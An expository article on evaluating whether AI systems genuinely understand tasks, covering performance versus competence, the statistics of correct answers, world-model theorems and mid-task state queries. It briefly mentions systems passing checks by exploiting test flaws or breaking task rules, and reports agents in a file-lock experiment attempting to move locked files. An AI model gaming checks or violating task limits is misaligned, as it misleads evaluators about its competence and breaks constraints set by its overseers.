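# Measuring whether an AI system understands the task it is performing

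## What it means to understand a task

People who evaluate artificial intelligence mostly judge a system by its results, such as whether a program runs, a form is complete or an answer matches the key. A system can succeed by keeping track of what it is doing, but it can also succeed through memory, luck or exploiting a flaw in the test, and then it may well fail when conditions change. Researchers who study task understanding try to distinguish these cases by looking for a task model, which is whatever in a system lets it track the state of its task, predict the effects of actions and apply the task's rule. Most of the systems they study are large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of these models now work as agents, carrying out long jobs step by step with tools such as a web browser.

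### A lamp and its switch

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. A lamp is in a closed room, and its push switch is outside the door. Each press turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. A system learns the lamp's starting state, say off. After that, it is told each time someone presses the switch, but not whether the lamp is on. When these announcements stop, the system must make sure the lamp is off, either by pressing the switch or by leaving it alone. It may touch nothing but the switch.

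The state of a task is the set of facts at a given moment that determine which actions are possible and what they will do. For the lamp, this is a single fact, whether it is on or off. The colour of the lampshade is not part of the state because it doesn't affect what a press does. If the bulb burned out after a hundred presses, the number of presses so far would be part of the state. A transition is the change from one state to the next that an action or event causes. The lamp has two transitions, off to on and on to off. The history is the sequence of actions, events and observations so far, such as the lamp starting off and then being pressed three times. The goal is the condition that must hold at the end, together with any limits on how to reach it. A task consists of a starting state, the available actions, a rule that determines which transition each action causes, and a goal.

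History and state differ in size. After twenty presses the history has twenty-one entries, the starting state and the twenty presses, and the state is still one fact. If 0 stands for off and 1 for on, the state after *n* presses is

*s*ₙ = (*s*₀ + *n*) mod 2,

the remainder when the starting state plus the number of presses is divided by two. All that still matters about the past is where the lamp started and whether *n* is odd or even. A system can store every announcement and count them when the time comes, or it can keep one bit and flip it each time. Both methods work. What it cannot do is read the answer off the latest message, because every message is the same. A chess program that sees the whole board before each move has much less need of memory.

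### Five abilities

A task model makes a difference to what a system can do. On the lamp, a system that has one should be able to do five things:

1. Report the current state. After three presses from off, it answers "on".
2. Foresee an action's effect. Told that the lamp is on, it predicts that one press will turn it off, before anyone presses.
3. Treat equivalent histories alike. One press, three presses and seventeen presses all leave the lamp on, so the system should act the same way after each, and go on doing so whatever presses follow.
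4. Apply the rule in new ways. It copes when the lamp starts on, when a second switch also flips the lamp, or when someone gives the final state and the number of presses and wants to know how the lamp began.
5. Respect the goal and its limits. It leaves the lamp off, and it gets there with the switch, not by cutting the power to the building.

Philosophers have arrived at similar lists. In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues cite James Woodward's view that grasping how a system works means being able to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. Predicting a press that nobody has made yet answers such a question. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) emphasizes that the system must contain an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable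 connection to the thing it models and supports reliable prediction.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) divides understanding into three tiers, which the lamp example roughly illustrates. A system with conceptual understanding uses the same internal representation for "someone pressed the switch" and "the button went down again". A system with state-of-the-world understanding also tracks whether the lamp is currently on. A system with principled understanding replaces memorised cases with the compact rule behind them, which here is that each press flips the lamp between on and off.

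A system can have some of the five abilities and lack others. Suppose a system stores a table with the right answer for every run of up to ten presses from off. It reports the state perfectly within that range, but has no entry for an eleventh press or for a lamp that starts on. Another system might know the flip rule, and always predict correctly when told the lamp's state, but lose count at around the fifteenth announcement. Its fault is in tracking, and one reminder of the true state would correct it for a while. A system can also track the lamp without error but leave it on, because the lamp started on and the system took its job to be leaving things as it found them.

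Errors in handling equivalent histories are harder to spot. Suppose a system correctly answers "off" after two presses and after four. After one more press in each run, it answers "on" in the shorter run and "off" in the longer one. The lamp was in the same state before the last press in both runs, but the system was carrying forward something different. An evaluator who checked only the first answers would have missed this.

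Chen and colleagues recommend specifying both the system and the target when asking "Does S understand T?" A language model that loses count at fifteen announcements may never lose count if it can write a tally in a file. In that case the ability belongs to the model together with its file, and an evaluator who credits it to the model alone will overestimate what the model can do without the file. The target needs to be specific too, because perfect results on the lamp task are evidence that the system understands that task, but hardly any evidence that it understands electrical wiring.

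### Performance and competence

Psychologists had to judge hidden abilities from visible behaviour long before language models existed, and their main tool for doing so is a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains it as the difference between what a system knows (its competence) and what it does (its performance). For example, a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense, and a listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses still knows the grammar but has run short of working memory. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, give a version that suits machines better because it avoids the word "know". They define performance as observed behaviour, such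 as a test score, and competence as the general ability that the test is meant to measure.

Either performance or competence can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics is competent but performs badly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), which uses both examples, argues that researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely to successes. They ask whether a model succeeded without competence, but seldom whether a competent model failed for some other reason.

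Firestone's examples from psychology show how to tell whether a failure comes from a missing ability or from an obstacle to using it. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when experimenters show them puppet shows in which an object either rests on a surface or floats unsupported, they stare longer at the floating one, as if surprised. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract may be all that prevents them. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since he failed even when he did not have to speak, there is good reason to think that he lacked the ability itself.

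*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists obstacles specific to language models: the format of the prompt, the way the software splits text into pieces, the length of the input and restrictions on the output. It describes a model that could not answer a psychological test in the required format but could still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. In the lamp task, a system might track every press correctly and score zero because it wrote "dark" when the grader accepted only "off".

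Beger and colleagues gave three reasoning models puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from examples on a coloured grid, and they examined the rules the models wrote down as well as the answers. Accuracy overstated the models' grasp of the intended ideas when the grids were encoded as text and understated it when the same grids were presented as images. This gap between accuracy and understanding doesn't excuse every failure, though. Anyone who blames a failure on some obstacle should be able to name the obstacle and, where possible, rerun the test without it.

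### Behaviour and what lies behind it

An evaluator can gather evidence of competence from a system's behaviour and from its internal workings. Chen and colleagues use an invented case to show how people can agree on all the facts and still draw opposite conclusions. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's formula, *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. It scores only 76% because the formula ignores air friction. One scientist considers the score at least part of what understanding is, and prefers LOOK-UP. Another treats the score as indirect evidence, looks at how the programs work, and prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues call the view that understanding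 consists in successful behaviour "ability-based", and the view that it consists in the right internal structure "model-based".

Better behavioural tests narrow the gap between these two scientists. If an evaluator gives both programs a time that is missing from the table, EQUATION answers correctly and LOOK-UP fails. But any set of tests is finite. With the lamp initially off, a table of answers for up to ten presses gives the same results over that range as a bit that flips at each press. An evaluator who never tested past ten presses could not tell the two apart from their answers, but looking inside could distinguish them at once.

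Internal evidence also has a weakness, because a system might contain a bit that flips at every press but has no influence on anything the system says or does. Chen and colleagues make the same point about people: we would hesitate to say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if a scan found the law encoded in that person's brain. Researchers who find a trace of the state inside a model therefore also alter that trace to see whether the behaviour changes to match.

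Beckmann and Queloz add that one model can contain many mechanisms operating side by side, from verbatim recall of training text to compact general rules. They therefore ask which mechanism a model uses on a given task, and think it unhelpful to ask how much language models as a class understand.

### The dispute over the word

People have long disagreed about whether any of this counts as understanding. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a computer which could pass for a human in written conversation should count as intelligent. The classic objection is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching strings of symbols by shape alone. The people outside call some of the writing a story and some of it questions, and they call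 the symbols he hands back answers. His answers eventually become as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

Defenders of the first reply Searle considers concede that the man does not understand Chinese, but argue that he is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper does understand it. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would understand no more than before. If defenders insist that a subsystem within him now understands Chinese, their only ground is that it produces the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is what is in dispute. This is a fair objection, but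 Searle's own argument has a similar gap. The man's failure to find any understanding of Chinese in himself settles the question only if he would have to be aware of whatever the memorised system understood, and a defender of the reply has no reason to grant that.

Searle's objection applies to more systems than the objection to look-up tables does. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by retrieving stored responses from enormous tables, and argued that it would have no intelligence however well it talked. Someone with Block's worry about the lamp could open the system, find a bit that tracks the lamp's state instead of a table, and be at least partly reassured. This would not reassure Searle, because he argued that no formal procedure is sufficient for understanding. A man in a room could track the lamp perfectly by turning over a tile each time a certain squiggle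 arrived, without knowing that there was a lamp.

Many philosophers agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. On the Chinese room, 67% held Searle's view and 18% thought that the room does understand, according to *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a report on the blog SelfAwarePatterns.

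By contrast, a tradition that goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein holds that understanding the word "bottle" means being able to use it properly in different contexts. On that view, having all five abilities would be enough for a system to understand the lamp task. Others look for a compromise. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) grants that such models can have functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have the embodied, experiential kind that people have. Some philosophers also require the right causal history, such as contact with real lamps or with people who have seen them.

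*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the dispute to differing assumptions about what understanding requires, more than to disagreement over what the systems do. That seems right about Searle, who assumes that the system's answers are perfect. It is less true of arguments over particular models, where people also disagree about what the models do. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) object to critics who treat failure on certain puzzles as proof that a model lacks a capacity entirely, because capacities come in degrees. Searle would accept that his own understanding of French and German is a matter of degree, but he holds that the computer has no understanding at all.

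Tests of the five abilities cannot settle this philosophical question. A follower of Wittgenstein would count a perfect record on the lamp as understanding, Searle would count it as a good simulation, and neither would have misread the results. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, suggest that people use the concept of understanding largely as a stand-in for robust competence, to identify quickly whom to trust and learn from. Someone deciding whether to leave a system alone with the switch needs to know about that competence, and can learn a good deal about it without answering the philosophical question.

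## What a correct final output does and does not show

The easiest thing to check about a system is usually whether it got the right result. A right result is evidence that the system has a task model, but the evidence is weaker the more easily the system could have produced the same result without one. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, can be used to calculate how much the result should count.

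### The weight of one success

Suppose an evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to have a task model or to rely on a shortcut, meaning a method that gives right answers on the test items without using the rule the test is about. The probability of a task model is then 0.5 before the test begins. Suppose also that a system with a task model would get a certain item right 95% of the time, allowing for slips, and that the shortcut would get it right 60% of the time. If the system answers correctly, the new probability is

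(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

The numerator is the chance that the system has a task model and answers correctly. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the system uses the shortcut and answers correctly. One correct answer raises the evaluator's probability that the system has a task model only from 0.5 to 0.61. On an item where the shortcut works 10% of the time, it would raise that probability to 0.90.

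Making an item harder doesn't necessarily make it a better test. If the extra difficulty halves the success rates of both the task model and the shortcut, to 47.5% and 30%, a right answer still brings the evaluator's probability that the system uses a task model to 0.61, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. The useful items are those that a task model gets right and the shortcut gets wrong.

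Wrong answers are also evidence. On the first item, a wrong answer lowers the probability that the system has a task model to 0.11, because a system with one would fail only 5% of the time, while the shortcut fails 40% of the time. That figure assumes there is no other source of error. If an awkward answer format made even a system with a task model fail 40% of the time, a wrong answer would leave the probability unchanged.

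Adding more items to a test may not help distinguish a task model from a shortcut, because items on the same test are rarely independent. A shortcut that works on one tends to work on all the others of its kind. If the shortcut had an independent 60% chance on each item, ten right answers in a row would raise the probability of a task model to 0.99. Suppose instead that the shortcut has a 60% chance of fitting this kind of item, and that if it fits, it gets every such item right. The first success still raises the probability to 0.61. Each further success then lowers it slightly, because a shortcut that fits never fails, while a system with a task model still gets one item in twenty wrong. The chance of ten successes in a row is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 with a task model and 0.60 with a shortcut, so the probability returns to 0.5.

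The table of answers for the lamp, which stops at ten presses, is a shortcut of this kind. On an eleventh press it is no better than a coin toss, and five right answers on separate runs of that length or longer would raise an evaluator's probability that the system has a task model from 0.5 to 0.96. But to find out where the table ends, the evaluator has to suspect that the system is using one, or at least try long runs. The 60% and 10% in these examples are also invented. Real evaluators have to estimate how often a system could be right without a task model, and researchers have measured several ways that happens.

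### Guesses and faulty derivations

Guessing is the simplest shortcut, and how often it works depends on the form of the question. A coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so one right answer to such a question can at most double the odds that the system has a task model. Questions with more possible answers are harder to guess. *FaithSieve* (2026), a study of a method for checking mathematical proofs, allows a comparison of both kinds of question on the same proofs. Using the method, the language model GPT-5.4 judged 350 proofs of olympiad problems, 197 of them faulty. It correctly classified 328 of them, or 94%, as correct or incorrect. If a faulty proof counts as a success only when the model also located the first error, the total falls to 285, or 81%. In the other 43 cases, the model rejected a faulty proof but pointed to the wrong place. On 200 university-level proofs,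 the stricter scoring reduced the number of successes from 185 to 169.

An evaluator who rejected every olympiad proof without reading it would have got 56% of the verdicts right, so a correct verdict alone is weak evidence of understanding. GPT-5.4 did not necessarily guess in all 43 cases. It may have found a real flaw later in the proof, or correctly judged that something was wrong without finding the exact step.

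Longer answers are harder to guess, but a system can still reach them through bad reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for such cases in physics. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write solutions in numbered steps to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They kept only questions that required an exact answer and several steps of physical reasoning, which left little room for lucky guesses or recall of a fact. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right final answer, but 24 of those 154, about one in six, contained a reasoning error. A model can make an error and still reach the right answer if a later error cancels the first, or if the model has memorised the answer and would have given it regardless of its written steps.

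The count of 24 is uncertain. Physicists checked about three-quarters of the solutions, and two language models debated all of them. Where both groups had checked a solution, they agreed 79% of the time on whether it contained an error. The lead author settled the disagreements, including the labels of 16 of the 24. Some of the errors may also have been harmless, because the labels record the first false claim in a solution even if nothing later depended on it. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution had an error, but only 43% of the time on which step it was in. If olympiad proofs resemble physics solutions in this respect, experts might also disagree about some of the 43 misplaced errors in *FaithSieve*.

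Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, argue that scoring only the answers inflates results, because models sometimes reach right answers through plausible but spurious inferences. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, requires proofs in a simple logical notation that a program can check line by line. The problems are abstract and require no mathematical knowledge, so recall helps little. Three models from 2025 had similar scores on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems with short answers: GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94% and DeepSeek 3.1 49%.

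Two models that were half a point apart on answers were 45 points apart on proofs. Part of that gap may reflect skill at writing formal proofs in an unfamiliar notation rather than skill at mathematics. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often wrote proofs containing a bad inference that they rejected when shown it on its own. Such a model seems able to apply the relevant rule to a single step but not consistently throughout a longer task. A faulty derivation therefore weakens the evidence that a right answer provides, but does not prove that the system lacks the competence.

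A derivation can contain no errors and still use a rule other than the intended one if both rules give the same answer on every test item. This happened in some of Beger and colleagues' grid puzzles.

### Weak checks

In the cases so far, the final answer was correct, but often a score shows only that some check accepted the answer. A program can pass every test its author wrote and still fail on the first unusual input. An answer key can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. A system gets credit for reproducing such an answer and loses a point for giving a better one. The reviewers also dropped a question about metal fatigue because its official answer assumed a limit of ten million load cycles, although one million is an equally standard choice.

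A pass is weaker evidence of a task model when the check is lenient. If the check accepts 30% of wrong answers on the item where the shortcut is right 10% of the time, the shortcut passes 37% of the time and a system with a task model passes 96.5% of the time. A pass then raises the probability of a task model from 0.5 to 0.72, whereas a perfect check would raise it to 0.90.

Checks can also reject correct answers. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, compared two DeepSeek models with three Qwen models on 150 mathematics questions. When a program matched answers by fixed rules, the DeepSeek models scored 7.89 percentage points lower than the Qwen models. Yang and Hou then had three language models recheck answers the program might have wrongly rejected, and accepted those that all three judged correct. With those answers accepted, the DeepSeek models scored 6.89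 points higher than the Qwen models.

This does not show that the DeepSeek models were better, because the second check was uneven. It covered 70 of the 75 DeepSeek responses that the program had not accepted, but only 24 of the 77 from Qwen. Of the remaining 53 Qwen responses, 49 had reached the length limit before giving a final answer, so there was nothing to check. The original scores had therefore counted at least three kinds of response as failures: wrong answers, right answers in a form the program did not recognise, and responses with no final answer. Only the wrong answers are much evidence of whether a model can do the mathematics.

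A system can also pass a check by breaking the task's rules. When this is possible, even a perfect pass record doesn't show whether the system respects the task's goal and limits.

### One try and many

Most published scores are based on a single try at each item, so a lucky correct answer counts as much as a reliable one. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much inconsistency this hides. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 86%, and the lowest score among them was 80.5%.

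The same five models got every family right at least once in several tries, so their failures look more like lapses than missing abilities. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers came from questions that depended on reading a picture, and a model that miscounts the mugs may still have understood what it had to count. The 86% is also not a success rate for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong at least once in four tries.

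Repeating a question can still help. If the shortcut from the first calculation succeeds at random on 60% of tries, three successes in a row raise the evaluator's probability that the system understands the task from 0.5 to 0.80, compared with 0.61 after one success. But a table of stored answers gives the same reply every time, so an evaluator can detect it only by changing the question.

### When broad success requires a model

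Defenders of final outputs can reasonably reply that the shortcuts described so far all have a limited range, so if a system succeeds at a wide enough variety of goals, there may be no shortcut left that could explain it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. It shows that any agent that is competent at enough multi-step goals must contain a world model, defined as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which give how likely each next state *s*′ is for each state *s* and action *a*.

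The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state at every step and that its policy, the rule for choosing the next action, always gives the same action for the same history and goal. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal requires some condition to hold now, at the next step or eventually. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

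The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *d* times the best chance any agent could have, where *d* is the failure rate. With *d* = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's design or training.

To extract the model, the evaluator gives the agent either-or goals and watches its first move. In a variant of the lamp example, the agent can see the lamp through a window, and the switch is worn. Pressing the switch when the lamp is off lights it with probability *P*, which the evaluator wants to infer from the agent's behaviour. Pressing it when the lamp is on sometimes turns the lamp off, and the agent can also wait. The agent's goal is either to press now and then light the lamp at most *k* times in the next 20 presses made while it is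 off, or to wait now and then light it more than *k* times in those 20 presses.

The first action commits the agent to one of the two options. After that, every press on the unlit lamp succeeds with the same probability *P*, whatever the agent's skill, so a competent agent must start by choosing the more likely option. Suppose *P* is 0.7. When *k* is 13, the chance of at most 13 successes is 0.39 and the chance of more is 0.61, so the agent waits. When *k* is 14, the chances are 0.58 and 0.42, so the agent presses. An evaluator who raises *k* step by step sees the first action change at 14 and estimates *P* as 14/20, or 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to change at the same point. If it pressed when *k* was 13, it would succeed at most 39% of the time, but it needs to succeed about 55% of the time, which is 90% of the 61% available.

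In general, the estimate of a transition probability *P* differs from the true value by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) ).

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the state and taking the action and one for the outcome. The first move uses one more, so a goal with *N* attempts has depth 2*N* + 1. For *P* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.105 at depth 51 (25 attempts) and about 0.053 at depth 201 (100 attempts), so quadrupling the attempts halves the bound. Even a poor agent has to contain a good model if its goals are deep enough. With *d* = 0.9, the bound is 0.05 at depth 2,001.

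The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If a transition has a 1% chance, the error bound at depth 201 with *d* = 0.1 is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still treat the event as impossible. This matters because many of the events an evaluator would most like a system to foresee, such as accidents, are rare.

Under its assumptions, the theorem reduces the chance that a system without an accurate model would pass to zero, which no run of similar test items can do. To apply it, the evaluator needs evidence, for every transition, that the system is competent at goals that depend on that transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each needs its own series of either-or goals. A high average on an ordinary benchmark doesn't provide this evidence, since a system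 can score well overall and still fail completely on some kinds of goal.

Richens and colleagues tested how much this matters in a randomly generated environment of that size. Their agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered good estimates as long as the agents did well on average. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 600. These agents planned with an explicit world model that the method had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a world model from an agent's behaviour, but it does not test whether an agent built without a world model would acquire one.

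### Immediate goals, chance and hidden states

The main theorem applies only to agents that can achieve multi-step goals. A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, which they must achieve with their next action. Even a perfect record on such goals places no limit on any transition probability. With the worn switch, for example, an agent that must have the lamp lit at the next moment should press if it is off and wait if it is on, whether a press works 60% of the time or 99% of the time. The agent needs to know which action is better, but not how much better or how likely it is to work. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice there is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices. Many benchmark questions ask for a single answer, which makes them closer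 to immediate goals than to the long goals of the main theorem.

Real agents often act partly at random and see only part of their environment, and the original proof covers neither situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options of every either-or goal would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would contain no information. The guarantee is also looser for these agents. With *P* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1 and 100 attempts, the error can be as large as 0.079, compared with 0.053 for an agent that never randomises. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that do not randomise, simpler goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, such as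 succeeding on every one of several attempts or failing on every one of several others.

The result for hidden states is odder because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Success in the theorem depends on what happens in the environment, so an agent could light the lamp the required number of times behind a closed door and never find out. It can therefore satisfy the theorem without being able to say whether the lamp is on at any given moment. Cifuentes notes that the best policy for these goals can move almost entirely at random. The only intelligent step is the first, when the agent chooses the more likely option. The result might not hold if the goals were about what the agent observes, because the agent might then do perfectly without knowing the true probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

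### A model in the policy

When Richens and colleagues say that an agent contains a world model, they mean that its policy determines one. Anyone who can give the agent enough goals and record its first actions can work out the transition probabilities, but that person does the last part of the reasoning. The agent that changes its first action at *k* = 14 behaves as if it believed that the switch works 70% of the time. The theorem doesn't require the number 0.7 to exist anywhere inside the agent, or the agent's behaviour to come from planning. The paper explicitly makes no claim about how the agent uses the model or what it knows.

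A huge table listing the best first action for every either-or goal, and the best way to continue afterwards, would satisfy the theorem as well as any planner. It would contain a world model in the same sense, since its entries would determine the probabilities. The theorem shows that a competent agent must have this information, but not whether the agent holds it as a compact rule or an enormous list. Block's worry about stored responses would therefore still apply to an agent that performed perfectly on these goals.

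The theorem also does not imply that an agent can report its model. Its conclusion concerns actions that depend on the history and the goal. A language model might choose every press correctly and still answer wrongly when someone asks how often the switch works, because nothing in the proof connects the process that chooses actions to the process that answers questions. An agent may also have an accurate model but plan so badly with it that its choices do not reveal the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then miss knowledge that examining the agent's internal activity might find.

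## Asking for the current state in the middle of a task

A system may choose good actions and still be unable to report the current state of the task, so an evaluator can test this ability directly. The evaluator stops the task partway through, asks a question about the current state (a state query), and checks the answer against the true state. On the lamp task, the evaluator could ask "Is the lamp on now?" after the third or the seventeenth announcement.

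### Freezing the simulator

The method comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In the 1980s the engineer Mica Endsley developed its best-known form, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), and later described it in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). Most of its early uses involved fighter pilots. A pilot flies a simulated mission, and at a random moment the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks questions at three levels, which are perception (for example, how fast is an enemy aircraft flying?), comprehension (is it a threat?) and projection (where will it be in a minute?). The experimenter checks most of the answers against the simulator's records, and an expert observer judges the rest.

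Endsley preferred asking pilots about the situation to watching how they behaved, because behaviour depends on more than awareness. A pilot who knows exactly where the enemy is can still miss. Asking after the flight would be less reliable, because by then the pilot may have forgotten.

The freezes come at unpredictable times so that pilots cannot prepare for them. The experimenter also draws the questions at random from a list covering everything a pilot needs to know, because pilots who expect questions about fuel will watch the fuel gauge. An apparent gain in awareness may then only be attention taken from something else.

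The main worry about SAGAT was that the interruptions might change how people fly. Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions. In a third of them the pilots knew there would be no freeze, in a third they expected one that never came, and in a third they expected one and got it. The number of aircraft they shot down and the number they lost did not differ significantly between conditions. With only six pilots, this is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

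SAGAT seems to detect real differences in awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of such methods, cites an analysis of 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, for example because one group had more expertise. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of these studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the procedure properly.

### From pilots to language models

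Researchers have borrowed parts of this approach for machines. Gonzalez et al. considered SAGAT for evaluating a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes SA-Bench as testing language models on perception, comprehension and projection. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) divides awareness in wargames into recognising targets, recognising how units relate and assessing the overall situation. In writing about AI, however, "situational awareness" often refers to a different ability, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.

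*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) comes closer to Endsley's freeze. It adds yes-or-no questions about the environment to an agent's interaction history and compares the answers with the truth. Because a question's wording can bias a model towards "yes" or "no" regardless of what has happened, the method corrects for this before scoring. The corrected answers correlated with what the agents did.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) measures models' awareness of risk without asking them questions. It cut recorded agent runs off just before a risky decision and had 20 models write the next thought and action. Each thought was graded on a four-level scale based on Endsley's, from no recognition of the risk to a prediction of its consequences. This method avoids directing the model's attention to the risk, but a model gets no credit for anything it doesn't write down. The grades are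 also rough, since human annotators agreed on the level only 64% of the time.

Tests of whether language models can track changing states came before most of this work on agents. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) cites Kim and Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023) among the studies showing that models can track things through a sequence of operations. Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment adds a task in which the model must also act on the state.

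### How to write a state query

Blank displays force a pilot to rely on memory, but a language model usually still has the whole history in its prompt, so a question whose answer is written there tests only reading. The evaluator should therefore choose facts that the history determines but does not state, such as whether the lamp is on after a third press of its switch. The fact should also matter to the next action, and the agent must have had some way to know it. If someone pressed the switch without telling the agent, a wrong answer is not evidence that the agent failed to track the lamp's state.

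An evaluator can find the true answer by replaying the recorded history through the task's rules. For the lamp, this takes a single line of arithmetic. In a task with many objects, a program can start from the initial state and apply every logged action and event in order. Replay works only if the log is complete and the rules are known. Otherwise, the evaluator has to inspect the environment directly or, like Endsley, rely on an expert.

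An evaluator can copy a language model in the middle of a task, which is not possible with a pilot. The evaluator asks the copy a question, records the answer and discards the copy. The original run continues unaffected, so the question cannot remind the agent of something it had overlooked. Each question should go to a separate copy so that one answer cannot help with the next. Random timing also matters less than it did for pilots, so the evaluator can ask when the state matters most.

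The evaluator must also decide whether the model may reason before it answers. Reasoning lets the model work out an answer when asked, while an immediate answer shows what it has readily available. If the agent acts without reasoning but reasons before answering, the evaluator may credit it with knowledge it did not have when it acted.

Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, and a rule that assumes nothing has changed is a more demanding baseline than guessing. In the file task that Mouseli and Moayedi used, a rule that repeated the last value written in the history was right 76% of the time, averaged equally over locked and unlocked files, so a system could get that score while ignoring every change made after that value was written. It helps to score the cases where the last written value is out of date separately, because the rule is always wrong on them, while a coin toss is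 right half the time.

Some answers are lists, such as all the locked files. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising fleets of drones, scores these by dividing the number of items that appear in both the answer and the correct list by the number that appear in either. If files A and B are locked and the answer is "B and C", the score is 1/3, because leaving out A and including C both lower it.

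### The file-lock experiment

Mouseli and Moayedi built a small file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It learns which files are locked at the start and gives one command per turn for up to eight turns. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The agent sees which file changed but not whether it is now locked. It can work this out from the history or use a turn to check the file.

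The experiment used two small open models from the same developer, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either write out reasoning before a command or give the command directly. The main measure was the violation rate, the number of attempts to move or delete a locked file divided by all attempts to move or delete a file that had not yet been archived. Over 500 episodes per condition, Qwen3-8B had a violation rate of 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with it. Over 300 episodes per condition, Qwen3.5-9B had a rate of 15.2% without reasoning and between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

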